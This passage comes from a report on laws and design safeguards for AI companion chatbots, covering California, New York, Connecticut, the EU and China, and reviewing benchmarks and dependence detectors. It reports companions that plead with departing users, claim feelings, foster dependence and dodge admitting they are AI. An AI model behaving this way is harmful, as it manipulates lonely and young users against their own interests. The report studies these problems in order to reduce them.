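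Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If a company negligently left push notifications on for 10,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $50 million. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue, but emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and there is no minimum award like the $1,000 in SB 243.

Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors when it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the protections that replace them start six months later. As the two laws are worded, neither will require break reminders for children during those six months. A separate bill to widen SB 243's limits on sexual content stalled in August, when legislators moved it to the inactive file, according to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026).

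### New York and Connecticut

New York's law has been in force since November 5, 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. It requires companion companies to make reasonable efforts to detect users' suicidal thoughts and refer those users to help. Companies must also notify users that they are talking to an AI, both at the start of each session and every three hours, according to the Rockland County Business Journal. Unlike California's notices, these go to adults as well as children, whether or not anyone could be misled. Mara's user would therefore see more of them in New York than in California.

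New York legislators have also considered a New York State Senate bill that would keep companion features they consider unsafe away from minors.

Connecticut's rules are part of SB 5, a 39-section AI law that Governor Ned Lamont signed on May 27, 2026, according to WilmerHale's *What Companies Should Know About Connecticut’s New Omnibus AI Law* (2026). The companion rules will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Hunton, another law firm, reports that operators will have to respond to expressions of self-harm, prevent replies that encourage harm, and avoid "anthropomorphic deception". Depending on how officials and courts interpret that phrase, it could cover a companion that claims to have spent the afternoon thinking about its user. The law will also bar companies from offering under-18s companions capable of sexually explicit conversation, according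 to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*.

Only Connecticut's attorney general can enforce most of SB 5 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). A busy attorney general may never pursue a small companion app, whereas SB 243 lets a single injured user sue. But an attorney general can act on a pattern across thousands of users before any of them can prove an injury.

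By May, Washington, Oregon, Nebraska, Idaho, Iowa and Georgia also had rules for chatbots that can sustain relationships, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*.

### Europe and China

The European Union has no law specifically for AI companions, but its AI Act applies to them. The Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025 and protect adults as well as children.

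A companion that begs its user not to leave may be manipulative without breaking the first ban. In De Freitas's experiments, the most effective reply kept people talking for about 80 seconds longer than a plain goodbye, which is too little to count as significant harm. A regulator would probably need evidence of the effects on a user over months. It is also unclear how "purposefully" applies to a company whose model learned to plead during training without anyone intending it.

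The Act's disclosure rules are newer. Mills reported in August 2026 that they had taken effect and that the European Commission had published guidelines on applying them. Companies must tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious, so the rule, like California's, does little for people who knowingly chose an AI companion.

According to Mills, Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million in 2025 for inadequate age checks, for processing emotional data without a sufficient legal basis, and for not being open enough about how it used the data. The authority relied on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which covers any company that handles personal data. The fine shows that a regulator can penalise a companion company without a law written specifically for companion chatbots. But a company could handle personal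 data properly and still run a companion that makes users feel guilty for logging off to sleep.

China's rules address companion chatbots more directly. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies published them on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15, according to Latham & Watkins. According to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026), the rules cover AI that simulates human personality and ways of communicating in continuous emotional interactions. They bar content that could encourage minors to do unsafe things, trigger extreme emotions in them or promote harmful habits. Providers that don't comply can be liable, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

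The final Chinese rules are narrower than a December 2025 draft and exclude customer service bots and productivity tools, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance*. China's rules therefore cover services that provide sustained emotional interaction, while California's law covers systems capable of it. A general chatbot that people use mostly for work is more likely to fall outside China's definition. The Chinese approach regulates fewer ordinary tools but could fail to protect people who come to depend on one, as many did with GPT-4o.

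| Law | In force | Scope | Main duties | Minors | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs | Crisis protocol; AI notice if people would be misled | AI notice, break reminders and limits on sexual content, until January 2027 | Lawsuits by injured people |
| California, Adam's Law | January 2027; most duties from July 2027 | Same definition | Age checks, or child protections for everyone | Limits on memory, notifications, time and emotional pressure | Public prosecutors; lawsuits by harmed children |
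| New York | November 2025 | AI companions | Crisis protocol; AI notice at the start and every three hours | Same rules as for adults | Attorney general |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | January 2027 for companions | AI companions | Self-harm protocol; AI notice; no anthropomorphic deception | No sexually explicit companions | Mainly the attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Manipulation bans February 2025; disclosure August 2026 | AI systems in general | No harmful manipulation; AI notice unless obvious | Ban on exploiting vulnerability due to age | Public authorities, through fines |
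| EU data protection law, applied by Italy | Before companion laws existed | Companies handling personal data | Legal basis and openness about data use | Age checks at issue in the Replika case | Fine of €5 million against Luka |
| China | July 2026 | Services offering sustained emotional interaction | Limits on how models behave | No content that encourages unsafe behaviour or harmful habits | Government agencies; provider liability |

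### Dependence, unprompted messages and pressure to stay

The American companion laws are strongest on disclosure and suicide. These were sensible places to start, since a notice is easy to provide and a suicidal user may need help within minutes. The California Legislature's analysis, *SB 243* (2025), described the bill as addressing "emotional manipulation risks", but the final text contains very little about manipulation. BillTrack50's *CA SB243* (2025) summarises the bill as banning unpredictable rewards that encourage excessive engagement, although the law that Newsom signed has no such ban.

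A companion chatbot can therefore message an adult "thinking of you" at nine every evening and respond to each goodbye by pleading with them to stay, without breaking any specific rule in SB 243. The law also wouldn't cover most of the harm described among users of GPT-4o and Replika, apart from the suicidal crises. More frequent notices that the companion is an AI seem unlikely to solve this, given Cheng and colleagues' results.

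Adam's Law does address these problems for children. Turning off push notifications stops most unprompted messages, although it is unclear whether the rule would cover remarks a pendant speaks aloud. The ban on encouraging emotional reliance addresses dependence more directly than any break reminder. Turning off memory may reduce dependence less, because memory made little difference to people's attachment in the British trial, but it would stop a companion from carrying a mistaken note about a child's friend into later conversations.

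Pressure to stay is harder to write a rule about. A companion that says "You're leaving already?" to a departing 13-year-old is arguably discouraging a break, and "I exist solely for you" might also count as claiming a special relationship. "By the way I took a selfie today" does neither explicitly, but it is the type of reply that kept people longest in De Freitas's experiments. Adam's Law bans dark patterns, meaning designs that undermine people's choices, only in the interface for its safety features and controls, not in what a companion says.

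A company can avoid most of the requirements in Adam's Law by barring children, as Character.AI has done with open-ended chat. It must then check users' ages and publish its method, but it can treat adults as before. China seems to have been concerned more widely, since Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence among the risks that had become prominent before China's rules took effect.

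### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The United States has no federal law on companion chatbots, but the Federal Trade Commission questioned seven companies about them in September 2025: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). Luka, which makes Replika, was not among them, although campaigners had filed a complaint about Replika eight months earlier.

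The commission asked the companies about revenue, testing, and how they develop and approve characters, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb. The answers could show whether anyone there measured the effects of clingy goodbyes, which outsiders can only guess from the chatbots' replies. More than a year later, the commission does not appear to have published any findings.

CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) describes a broader FTC investigation of AI companies in September 2026, and subpoenas over safety incidents followed in October. Neither is a result of the companion inquiry.

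The companion inquiry concentrated on children and teenagers. In their February 2026 *Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots*, Senators Scott and Gillibrand raised the case of older people, pointing out that ageing affects parts of the brain involved in emotional control, learning and memory. An 80-year-old widower may be lonelier than most 15-year-olds and have nobody checking his phone, but Adam's Law has no protections written for older people.

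### Free expression

Companies could challenge these laws with the First Amendment argument that Character.AI used in the Garcia case. The argument is weakest against rules that require a company to state a plain fact, such as that its product is an AI. It is stronger against rules about what the product may talk about, and Adam's Law contains several. For example, a court might ask why a teenager can read a romance novel but can't have a companion play one of its characters.

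California's best reply is that a companion chatbot, unlike a novel, responds to the user, collects details about her loneliness and prompts her to return the next day. The law also expressly allows companions to give children suitable information about abuse, neglect and bullying. This reduces the risk that a frightened child will find these subjects blocked, although a cautious company may still block more than the law requires. No court has yet settled which of these restrictions are valid.

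The federal government may also challenge these laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, partly on free speech grounds, according to Nelson Mullins. An executive order can't override a state law the way an act of Congress can, and Connecticut and California both passed new companion chatbot laws after the order.

### Privacy and the cost of checking ages

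To give children special protection, a company has to find out which of its users are children. Under Adam's Law, an app will usually get this information from the phone's operating system, which collects the user's age when someone sets up an account. Eichen and Leong explain that the app receives only an age range (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over), which reveals far less than a passport does.

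Companies may not receive such a signal when people open a chatbot in a web browser. California's draft regulations would then allow them to estimate age from a face, check government identification, or use cryptography to confirm that someone is an adult without revealing anything else. Ticking a box that says "I am 18" would not be enough. Requiring face scans or identity documents is a serious drawback when people use the product to confess secrets, and a wrongly rejected adult might have to hand over more information to get back in. At least one teenager in Namvarpour and colleagues' collection left a platform rather than verify their face.

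Adam's Law lets companies skip the age check if they protect every user as though they were a child. This answers the privacy objection only for users who are happy with the defaults. If Mara's user wants it to remember her quarrel with Anna, she still has to prove her age, because the company can switch memory on only once it actually knows that she isn't a child.

Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans failed for social media and will fail for chatbots too. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. California's Adam's Law also relies heavily on parental controls, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. But parental controls work only if a parent takes part, and some of the loneliest children may have parents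 who won't. The law's strict defaults protect those children but also deny them features that other children's parents can turn on.

### Small developers

The California Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups opposed Adam's Law, while children's advocates supported it, according to the California Legislature. Ambrose counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in American states and warns that a patchwork of state laws is expensive to follow. A two-person company can't employ a team of lawyers to compare how often New York and Connecticut require notices, as OpenAI can, so it might block users in some states or give up.

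Companies can avoid some of this burden. Adam's Law lets a company reuse a risk assessment or audit it carried out under another law if the scope is similar enough. Eichen and Leong expect that largely the same methods of estimating age will meet the requirements of both California and Colorado, which has its own chatbot law.

Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue also don't need an independent audit before 2032. That would exempt Friend and many other companies that make only companions. They still have to assess risks, follow the rules on children's settings and face the same penalties per child. Auditors will start with large companies such as Google, although the apps that pressured departing users in De Freitas's audit were dedicated companions.

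The law is least clear about people who give their software away. It defines an operator as anyone who "makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state". A woman who builds a companion for herself is probably not an operator as the legislature meant the term. But if she publishes the code and a 15-year-old in California installs it, she may be one, even though she has no account system, earns no revenue and has no way of knowing that he exists.

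## Design safeguards and how well they have been tested

Most companion laws specify what companies must prevent but not how. Companies can build safeguards into model training, conversations, the companion's memory and unprompted messages, the app's interface, and the process for deciding which users to treat as children. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards on people and others only on model-generated text. Some are still proposals.

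| Where it acts | Safeguards | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Less warmth, less flattery, fewer claims of feelings | User trials for warmth and agreement; otherwise tests of model replies |
| Conversation | Detecting overreliance, referring users to other people | Detectors tested on old chats; responses to an alarm mostly proposed |
| Memory and initiative | Inspecting and deleting memories, limiting unprompted messages | One large user trial of having memory or not; limits exist in some software |
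| Interface | Break reminders, AI labels, small obstacles, easy exit | User experiments on labels and goodbyes; little on break reminders |
| Access by age | Age prediction, identity checks, settings for minors | In use, with little evidence on children's wellbeing |

### Benchmarks for companion behaviour

The best evidence is for training changes that make a model less warm or less agreeable, because the British trial and Cheng and colleagues' experiments compared how people responded to different versions. Developers who want to remove other habits, such as using pet names, usually have to rely on a benchmark, which is a set of test messages or scenarios with rules for scoring the replies.

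*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tests how chatbots respond to users who treat them as companions. Its authors used 53 Reddit posts about companionship with AI to identify 31 kinds of user behaviour, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people. Three language models then wrote 368 messages showing these behaviours. A reply counts as encouraging companionship if, for example, it claims feelings or isolates the user, and as keeping a boundary if it points the user towards other people or resists being treated as a person. A reply can do both. For example, one message told the chatbot that it was the only one who truly understood the user. OpenAI's o3-mini replied that it was always ready to listen, but also that the user deserved support from those around them. All four models tested encouraged companionship much more often than they kept boundaries.

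INTIMA tests models' replies to messages with no earlier conversation. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) gave models equally personal remarks after different conversations and scored the replies with INTIMA and two similar benchmarks. The replies could differ depending on how much the user had already confided, particularly in whether the model accepted or challenged the user's view of the situation. Most of these differences were still detectable after several turns of lighter talk. A model's reply to a first message about Anna may therefore be a poor guide to how it would reply after the user had confided in it for an hour.

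HumaneBench tests whether AI models still behave well when instructed not to. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being* reports that Building Humane Technology, a Silicon Valley collective, gave 15 models 800 prompts on subjects such as body image and unhealthy attachment. Many models scored higher when told to prioritise humane principles, but most became harmful when told to disregard them, and only four kept their safeguards. Built In reports that respect for users' attention is one of the eight principles used in scoring. This kind of test matters for companions because an app's developer writes the persona instructions and may want users to stay longer.

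The newest scores, from October 2026, are in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), which adapted 26 benchmarks, including HumaneBench and one on emotional dependence, and ran them on ten models. A language model plays a teenager or an adult and has up to six turns to get the chatbot to show a particular behaviour, changing tactics if the chatbot resists. Another model then judges whether the behaviour occurred.

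Across all 48,540 conversations, the models showed desirable behaviours in 68.7% of the tests for those behaviours and avoided harmful ones in 53.1%. They avoided harmful behaviours much less often on the emotional dependence benchmark (35.0%) and HumaneBench (34.0%). Claude Sonnet 5 scored best at avoiding behaviours that build dependence, at 59.7%. The models avoided pet names and endearments in 13.3% of tests, and avoided inviting the user to continue or come back in 1.7%.

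In one conversation, the simulated user felt unheard because their sister had responded to their work stress with unsolicited advice. Gemini 3.7 Flash at first distinguished its replies from human understanding, but when the user pressed the comparison, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". It also said that it lacked human empathy, so a check for honesty about being an AI could have missed the problem.

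These are stress tests, so the scores don't show how often ordinary users encounter such behaviour. They also don't show whether a model's users become less dependent. The researchers tested the models without the memory, persona instructions and safeguards of a finished app. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the ten models tested, judged every conversation. It agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of cases where several had rated the same conversation, but pairs of experts agreed only 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the criterion.

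Developers can report much higher scores on their own tests. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a new version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. On ImpactBench's criteria for avoiding dependence, OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models scored no higher than Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 59.7%. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because OpenAI chose both the conversations and the definition of a good reply for its own test. But the gap suggests that a developer's high score on its own test is weak evidence that it has solved the problem.

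A companion could also avoid every harmful habit and still give poor support. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test in Chinese and English, aims to distinguish substantive support, such as challenging someone when appropriate, from merely sounding warm. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom, although they were the most immersive.

### Telling reliance from overreliance

Benchmarks test a model before people use it. To protect a particular user, a company would also have to notice when her reliance is becoming harmful. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to identify signs of this in conversations. Their paper, *From Reliance to Overreliance*, defines overreliance as reliance that becomes more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy.

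The researchers used 44 earlier papers to list 14 behaviours that might indicate overreliance. These include seeking comfort from the AI, letting it judge whether one's feelings are justified, and saying that one no longer needs to talk to others. They used 69 papers on relationships to list 35 harms, such as loneliness, lost confidence and damage to other relationships. Keeping the two lists separate let them check whether the behaviours and harms occurred together.

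They applied the lists to conversations donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika. After they removed pure role-play, 114 transcripts from 110 people remained, and three to five annotators read each transcript. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts but in 9.8% of users' messages. Five transcripts contained 60.7% of the messages that showed any of these behaviours. Harm appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5%).

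The 63.2% is not a rate of overreliance, because Nguyen and colleagues don't consider the two most common behaviours harmful in themselves. These were treating the AI as a genuine companion and sharing one's private life with it. What they call emotional dependence, which includes seeking comfort from the AI, appeared in 16 transcripts (14%).

Some of the harms are also mild or are weak evidence of reliance. One man became upset when Replika asked for his name just after he had told it that his wife was cheating on him, but that might upset someone who didn't rely on it. The lists also overlap partly because one includes emotional dependence as a behaviour and the other includes dependency as a harm.

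The researchers then had three freely available language models look for each behaviour. Most of the behaviours were rare, so the researchers built test sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour in question. They scored the models with F1, which combines precision (P), the share of alarms that are correct, with recall (R), the share of real cases that the model finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

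For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one combination of model and prompt met the researchers' standard, which included an F1 of at least 0.70. The best F1 for detecting when users let the AI judge their emotions was 0.931. For detecting when users treated the AI as a genuine companion, it was only 0.700, perhaps because affection towards a companion looks much like ordinary politeness.

No combination detected any of the six cases in the transcripts where someone said they no longer needed to talk to others or returned compulsively. Six is a small sample, but these two behaviours are among the clearest signs that a companion is displacing people or that a user has lost control.

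The other scores may be somewhat optimistic. The researchers tried many combinations for each behaviour and reported the best one on the same data. The models could also read up to five turns after the message they were judging, which a real-time system would not have.

### Why most alarms could be false

A detector that does well on a test set can perform much worse in an app, where the behaviour it detects is rarer. Suppose a detector of overreliant users has a precision and recall of 0.9 on a test set of 500 people, one in five of whom is overreliant. It correctly flags 90 of the 100 overreliant people and wrongly flags 10 of the other 400, a false alarm rate of 2.5%.

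Suppose that only 1% of an app's 100,000 users are overreliant. The detector finds 900 of those 1,000 people, but it also flags 2.5% of the other 99,000, or 2,475 people. Nearly three-quarters of its alarms are false. If the rate were 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate of the share of ChatGPT users who show heightened attachment, the detector would raise 135 correct alarms and about 2,496 false ones. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that their precision figures do not apply at naturally occurring rates.

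One recommended safeguard is to respond to recurring patterns instead of single messages, which should reduce false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 2.5% of ordinary messages, someone who sends 50 has a 72% chance of triggering it at least once but less than a 1% chance of triggering it at least five times. These figures assume that the errors are independent, but someone who is always affectionate towards her companion could trigger the same mistake repeatedly.

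### Check-ins and referral to people

Nguyen and colleagues suggest matching the app's response to the user's behaviour. If a user keeps asking Mara whether she was right to be angry with Anna, the app could ask for the user's own view before the model gives its opinion. If she says Mara is all she needs, it could encourage her to consider other sources of support. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes similar plans at Carnegie Mellon University to warn users about unhealthy interactions or change how the chatbot replies. The researchers also hope to test companions on simulated users before release, but all these measures are still proposals.

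Chatbots already refer people to friends, therapists and crisis lines, but a referral can go badly. One woman in Nguyen and colleagues' data told her companion about family conflicts. When it encouraged her to see a therapist, she replied that she couldn't afford one and that she was beginning to hate herself. Another time, she followed its advice to talk to other people about her problems, and said this had helped her improve as a person. The suggestion she could act on seems to have helped more, a difference a company would miss if it only counted referrals.

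### Control over memory and unprompted messages

A memory page lets users read what a companion has stored about them and delete anything wrong or too private. Mara's user could find the mistaken note that Anna refuses to speak to her and delete it before it affected more advice. For the deletion to last, the company also has to remove the claim from any summaries that repeat it and stop the software from recreating the note from an old transcript.

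None of the large companion trials tested such a page. Since memory made little difference to attachment in the British trial, deleting memories may improve privacy and accuracy more than it reduces dependence.

A companion can also keep a memory without mentioning it. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) treats when and how a companion should use its memories as a separate design question. If Mara's user says she is leaving for a birthday party, she may not want to be reminded of the quarrel, even if the note about it is accurate.

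Code can also limit unprompted messages, as it does in some open-source systems. Before sending one, the program could check that the user has turned them on, that it isn't night, and that the user has written since the last one. An engineer can run the program through a thousand simulated days to confirm that the limit works, but this test doesn't show whether the limit makes users better off. A message that passes every check could still be manipulative, for example by claiming that the companion has been lonely all day.

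### Break reminders

In August 2025, OpenAI began reminding ChatGPT users to take a break during long sessions. According to 9to5Mac, the company says it measures success by return visits, not session length. This removes one reason to prolong conversations, but long sessions may not be the best sign of dependence.

Young adults' reports in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) suggested that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how their behaviour changes over time, may be more useful signs than session length. Someone who consults Mara for two minutes 40 times a day might never see a break reminder, and would count as one of the app's greatest successes if success were measured by return visits.

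Researchers at Drexel University propose usage tracking, limits that users set themselves, and emotional check-ins, according to Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots*. A weekly chart could show a user that she was having twice as many two-minute conversations as in March, which a timer that restarts with each session would not show.

Another approach makes users stop and think without asking them to leave. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) examines six small obstacles meant to direct people's effort towards the task and their own reasoning. The designers dropped ideas that mostly got in the way, such as random capital letters and shaking text.

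### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

People usually know that a chatbot is an AI without needing a label. In an experiment with 1,500 people, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 98% of those who saw no label knew they had talked to a chatbot. Nearly 30% of them falsely remembered seeing one. But telling people that the chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive.

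A warning about flattery was less successful. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people who had been in a dispute, for example over excluding someone, talked to a sycophantic model for eight turns while a disclosure label stayed above the chat. The label changed how they saw the model but not how much it influenced them. Perhaps people can resist persuasion once they know its aim, but a warning about flattery doesn't tell them the other person's side.

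In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argue that reminding people they're talking to a chatbot can do harm (University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). They point out that people form strong attachments to chatbots while knowing what they are, and often confide in them because a machine won't judge or tease them. Since confiding increases closeness, a reminder might strengthen the attachment it is meant to weaken.

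A reminder that the companion is not human could also make an isolated person feel more alone if the companion is their only source of support. Campos-Castillo warns that, in the most extreme case, someone told that their companion doesn't exist in this reality might think of leaving this reality to join the companion. One young person who died by suicide had expressed a similar wish in a final message.

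The argument that reminders don't prevent attachment is well supported. For example, the women who built their own companions still became attached to them. The claim that reminders cause harm is more speculative. A final message doesn't show that a reminder led to the death, and to measure the effect, researchers would have to randomly assign lonely users to receive reminders or not. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the two researchers are calling for research on the best wording, how reminders affect dependence, and when a service should pause them, such as during an emotional conversation. New York's law requires notices at fixed times and doesn't allow for such pauses.

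Users who ask whether they are talking to an AI can't count on an honest answer. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) found that longer instructions generally made models less likely to admit to being an AI, especially in role-play. Instructing models from Hume, a voice AI company, to always disclose that they are AI made them more likely to do so when the question was typed, but made almost no difference when it was spoken. A company that tests only text could therefore miss the problem in its voice companion.

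For someone in distress, the companion's next reply may matter much more than an accurate label. The editorial *When Compliance Is Not Safety* makes this point with the example of an upset teenager who turns to a companion late at night. It argues that safety then depends on how the system behaves, which disclosures and policy documents cannot guarantee.

### Making it easy to leave

A plain goodbye from the companion is one of the few safeguards with direct evidence from users. In De Freitas's experiments, the people who received one left soonest. It costs almost nothing to provide, although it may reduce the time people spend in the app.

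Many companions make leaving harder. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that ended each turn with another question. When one user left for school, his companion told him, "tonight, when you're done studying, I want to hear how it all went". A friend might well say this, and he may have liked it, but it also gave him a reason to return to the app that night.

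Deleting an account can be harder still. Neuroscience News reports that Character.AI warned users who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love we shared". A fairer deletion page would list what the company will delete, offer a copy of the conversations, and leave out the appeal to love.

### Guessing a user's age

Some services, including ChatGPT, use age prediction so that most adults don't have to show identification. A classifier estimates whether someone is under 18 from signals such as how they use the service, and the app applies stricter settings to anyone it classifies as a minor.

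Age classifiers inevitably make some errors. Suppose that 10% of an app's million users are minors, and that its classifier identifies 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. The app would protect 90,000 minors, miss 10,000, and restrict 45,000 adults. If the company lowers the threshold to catch more minors, it will also restrict more adults.

Age prediction also helps only if the companion treats the children it identifies better. In ImpactBench, the models avoided harmful behaviours slightly more often with simulated teenagers than with adults, by 2.7 percentage points. But they were 20 points less likely to give teenagers emotional support that didn't encourage dependence, for example by claiming personal affection. They were also 10 points more likely to claim to have thoughts or feelings about the teenagers. The last two comparisons each involve only about 30 conversations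 per age group, and the tests didn't cover special modes that some products offer to children.

### Protection, privacy and choice

To notice that a user is becoming dependent on Mara, the company has to analyse some of the user's most intimate conversations over weeks or months. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this could become surveillance, especially if a company keeps the results as a profile or uses them to increase engagement. Scores that identify users who struggle to leave would also show the company which customers are unlikely to cancel. The scores could also pass to a new owner, which the states warned could happen with the risk scores attached to some Character.AI users' chats. Nguyen and colleagues ran their detectors on their own machines so that the donated chats never went to an outside AI company. A companion company could take similar care and delete its scores quickly,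 but it would still have to analyse the conversations to produce them.

A clumsy response to dependence can hurt the people it is meant to protect. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year. The user knew it wasn't human, but after an update made it more distant, they felt rejected and manipulated, grieved, and stopped using it.

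If a company made companions colder for every user its detector flagged, its most attached users could be among those affected, and the 2,475 people flagged by mistake in the earlier example would lose a warm companion for no reason. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence. An unnecessary question about how someone is feeling does little harm, but a company shouldn't cut off a user's access or contact a third party based on an automated alarm alone.

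Even when a system detects risk accurately, it may be unclear whether the company should overrule an adult. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 45 older people with cognitive impairment who used AI for purposes such as health questions and memory exercises, including 12 who used it for companionship. The researchers distinguish safeguards that keep people involved in understanding and reasoning from those that restrict the system or pass decisions to someone else. Restrictions supported people with severe impairment but could limit those with mild impairment, who felt they had less autonomy. For example, a woman with mild memory loss might welcome a pause to check that she has understood advice about her medication, but resent an app that won't answer until her daughter approves.

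The finding about severe impairment comes entirely from caregivers, because none of the 11 people in that group gave an interview. Doctors and relatives can judge whether a restriction prevented a dangerous mistake, but they may not know whether the person minded it. Meng and colleagues similarly note that conflicts between safety and autonomy become less visible as people lose the ability to notice or resist restrictions.

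Most adults who use companions can still object, so a company can ask them what they want. Mara's user might decide that an hour's conversation every evening is worth having while she and Anna aren't speaking. If the hour has become three a month later, the app could show her that and let her decide what to do.
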